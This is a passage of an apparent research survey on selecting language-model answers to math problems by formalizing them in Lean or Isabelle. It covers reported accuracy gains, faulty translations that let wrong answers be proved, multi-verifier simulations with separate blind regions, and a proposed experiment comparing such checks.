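Jin Peng Zhou, Charles Staats and colleagues developed an early system of this kind with Isabelle, in *Don't Trust: Verify* (2024). It translated each candidate separately and tried to prove it. It also looked for translations whose assumptions contradict each other, because anything can be proved from a contradiction.

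*FANS* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2025) did the same with Lean. It counts votes only among the proved answers, and if the winner has too few votes, it uses the ordinary majority vote instead. This fallback limits the damage from bad translations but also discards some correct answers that the generator rarely gives.

With Mistral-7B as the generator, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 33.8% for the majority vote to 36.4%. With the stronger Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, adding Lean to a 72-billion-parameter reward model raised accuracy from 80.8% to 81.8%, or five problems. The 8.33% gain that the paper highlights on the 2023 AMC is relative. Accuracy there rose from 30.0% to 32.5%, or one problem out of 40. The results also depended heavily on the translator. When GPT-4o-mini translated for Mistral-7B, accuracy was 33.8%, the same as the majority vote.

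To avoid translating every candidate, Feng and Shi (2026), in *Formalize Once, Edit the Rest*, translated one and changed only the answer in that translation for the others. With eight candidates, this cut the number of translations about fivefold. In their main experiments, they didn't require a proof and returned the candidate that the generator ranked highest among those whose statements Lean accepted as well formed. Lean also accepts "2 + 2 = 5" as well formed, so this check can't establish that an answer is right. Because the candidates share one translation, a misreading in it affects all of them.

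In *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a prover that receives a problem translated into Lean with all the candidate answers, picks those it can prove and writes the proof. They tested it on 630 problems from MATH-500, AMC and AIME, using GPT-5.6 Sol as the translator. For Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small generator, a majority vote over eight solutions got 52.9% right. Trying to prove each candidate separately, and voting if none had a proof, raised this to 55.6%. The new prover reached 59.8%.

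Some of the last gain comes from the new prover's ability to propose its own numbers, not from better selection. On a third of the problems, none of the eight solutions was correct, so no ordinary selection rule could have helped. GPT-5.6 Sol is also far stronger than the generator, so it probably read many problems correctly that the generator had misread. A generator that translated its own problems might gain much less.

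### Faulty translations

In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, the problem is to find how many children share 12 candies if each gets 4. The translation left out the 4 and required only that the answer divide 12. Lean accepted a proof for the right answer, 3, and another for 6. Both proofs were valid because both numbers divide 12, but 6 doesn't answer the original question.

If a problem has only one answer and Lean accepts two, the translation must be wrong. This test flagged 1.8% of the problems that GPT-5.6 Sol translated. For three smaller open-weight translators, Lean accepted at least one answer for 46% of the statements and two different answers for 5.4%. So at least 12% of the statements with an accepted answer were faulty, and the share was higher on harder problems. Giving the translator a wrong answer to start from made no clear difference.

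Other language models can miss these faults. Lin and colleagues showed all 225 flagged statements from their experiments to Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-6 Astra. Both models classified 187 of them as faulty and 17 as faithful, and revised those 17 classifications only after being told that Lean had accepted two answers.

The test misses the errors that matter most for a wrong consensus. Suppose the translator overlooks "each" in the streaming problem, as the generator did. The formal problem then has exactly one answer, a saving of 42 dollars. Lean will accept a proof of 42, and no proof of the correct answer, 34, can exist. A rule that selects the proved answer will choose 42 even if most solutions gave 34.

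GPT-5.6 Sol's share of faulty translations is therefore at least 1.8%. Lean also accepted answers less often on the harder benchmarks, where the majority answer is more often wrong. When Lean accepts no answers, the system goes back to counting votes.

### Verifiers with separate blind regions

Every kind of check misses something, so combining several that miss different things seems natural. Rajput and colleagues simulated this with a model that sorts artificial inputs into ten classes. Each verifier has a random blind region covering 70% of the inputs, where it accepts any answer. Elsewhere, it accepts only answers that match the output of a strong classifier. A perfect teacher replaces every rejected answer, and the model learns from the replacements over eight rounds.

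A single verifier accepted 76% of the initial wrong answers. Four verifiers, each with its own blind region and able to reject an answer alone, accepted 40%. Using four verifiers instead of one also reduced the error remaining after training from 25% to 14%.

If the blind regions were the only weakness, all four verifiers would have accepted $.7^4$, or 24%, of the wrong answers, but they accepted 40%. Rajput and colleagues attribute the excess to the strong classifier, which sometimes agrees with a wrong answer outside the blind regions. The four verifiers seem to share this weakness. A single verifier accepted 76% of the wrong answers, so its classifier agrees with about a fifth of those outside its blind region. If the four classifiers erred independently, the combined rate would be $.76^4$, or 33%. If they all made the same errors, it would be 24% plus a fifth of the other 76%, or 39%,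 which is close to the measured rate. A shared error therefore probably accounts for much of what all four verifiers wrongly accept, even though the simulation was designed to keep their blind regions separate.

The simulation also understates the harm strictness can do, because its perfect teacher repairs every unnecessary rejection. GPT-4.1 rejected 15% of correct solutions to hard MATH problems. If four real verifiers each did so independently, together they would reject 48% of correct solutions. The 14% comes from an artificial task, so it doesn't indicate what error rate to expect in mathematics.

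### Counting the wrong majorities that each check rejects

None of these studies tests the different checks on the same wrong majority answers. A direct comparison would start with problems whose answer keys people have confirmed, and on which the generator's most common answer is wrong but at least one sample is right. Liu's results imply about 92 such problems for Qwen3-235B on OlympiadBench, so three or four sets of that size would supply 300.

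Each check would then judge the most common wrong answer and the correct one, and researchers would count how often it accepts, rejects or gives no verdict on each. A model from another family should solve the problem again and, as a separate check, read the solution. An equally strong model from the generator's own family should do the same, because otherwise researchers could mistake a stronger verifier for a more independent one. The checks should also include a program and a formal proof.

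For code and proofs, the generator and an outside model should each write one version of the program or translation. If Lean accepts the wrong answer with the generator's translation but not with the outside model's, the generator misread the problem. If Lean accepts it with both, either the two models misread the problem in the same way or the wording is misleading, and people would have to read those cases to find out which.
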